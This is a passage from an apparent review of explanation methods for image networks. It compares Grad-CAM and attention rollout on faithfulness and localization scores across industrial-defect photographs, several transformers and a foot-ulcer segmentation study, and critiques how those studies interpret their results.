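Jia and colleagues found the opposite ranking on their second dataset, MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. They used networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested 200 defective items. Deletion scores for Grad-CAM were 0.413 on the ResNet, 0.509 on Swin-Tiny and 0.671 on DenseNet121, compared with 0.770 for rollout on ViT-Tiny. At 256×256 pixels, Grad-CAM's grid grows to 8×8, so its 2×2 grid may have limited it on the wafers. But the networks, training and task also changed, and without scores for deleting pixels in random order, we can't tell how much of the ranking reflects the maps. Some networks may lose confidence faster than others when pixels are removed.

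Rollout nevertheless had the best localization score on the same photographs. Its overlap with the annotated defects was 0.244, against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM.

Comparing both methods on the same network avoids the problem of pairs. In Mehri and colleagues' deletion test, the uncorrected Grad-CAM+ beat rollout on five of the six further transformers where both could run. The exception was CLIP-H, where rollout scored 41.3 and Grad-CAM+ 33.0. In the earlier version of the paper, Mehri and colleagues (2024) also measured how well the maps matched object outlines, and Grad-CAM+ beat rollout on four of the six. In the deletion test, raw attention beat Grad-CAM+ on four of the six. It also beat rollout on all six, whereas Jia and colleagues found the reverse on ViT-Tiny. So rollout's weak results here don't count against attention maps in general, and combining the layers doesn't always help.

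A medical study found a sharper split between localization and faithfulness. Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, trained a network to outline diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. It consists of a convolutional encoder and decoder with a six-layer transformer between them. They compared Grad-CAM and rollout on 200 images:

| Measure | What it tests | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
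| Energy inside the mask | Localization | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Pointing game | Localization | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| Overlap after applying a cutoff | Localization | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| Insertion minus deletion | Faithfulness | −0.116 | −0.069 |

Grad-CAM put 87% of its map's total value, or energy, on the ulcer, while rollout put only 10% there. Rollout's peak still fell on the ulcer in most images, so its low energy score probably comes from weak values spread over the rest of the picture. Both methods did badly on overlap. The energy measure also particularly favors Grad-CAM here, because the network outputs an outline of the ulcer, and a map of what raises that output will tend to resemble it.

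Asare and colleagues conclude that rollout is significantly more faithful (p = 0.038), but acknowledge that the effect is small. The negative values are a bigger problem because, if both tests replaced missing pixels in the same way, each of these maps would have done better with its ranking reversed. Asare and colleagues treat a value closer to zero as more faithful, but by the usual reading both rankings were poor, and rollout's was the better of the two.

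Rollout also covers only the transformer in the middle of this network. When Asare and colleagues trained the network without the transformer, the overlap between predicted and true ulcers didn't fall (the Dice index was 0.808 without it and 0.804 with it). The full network may still use its transformer, but much of the information can pass through the convolutional layers and the skip connections around it, and a map built from attention weights doesn't show those paths.
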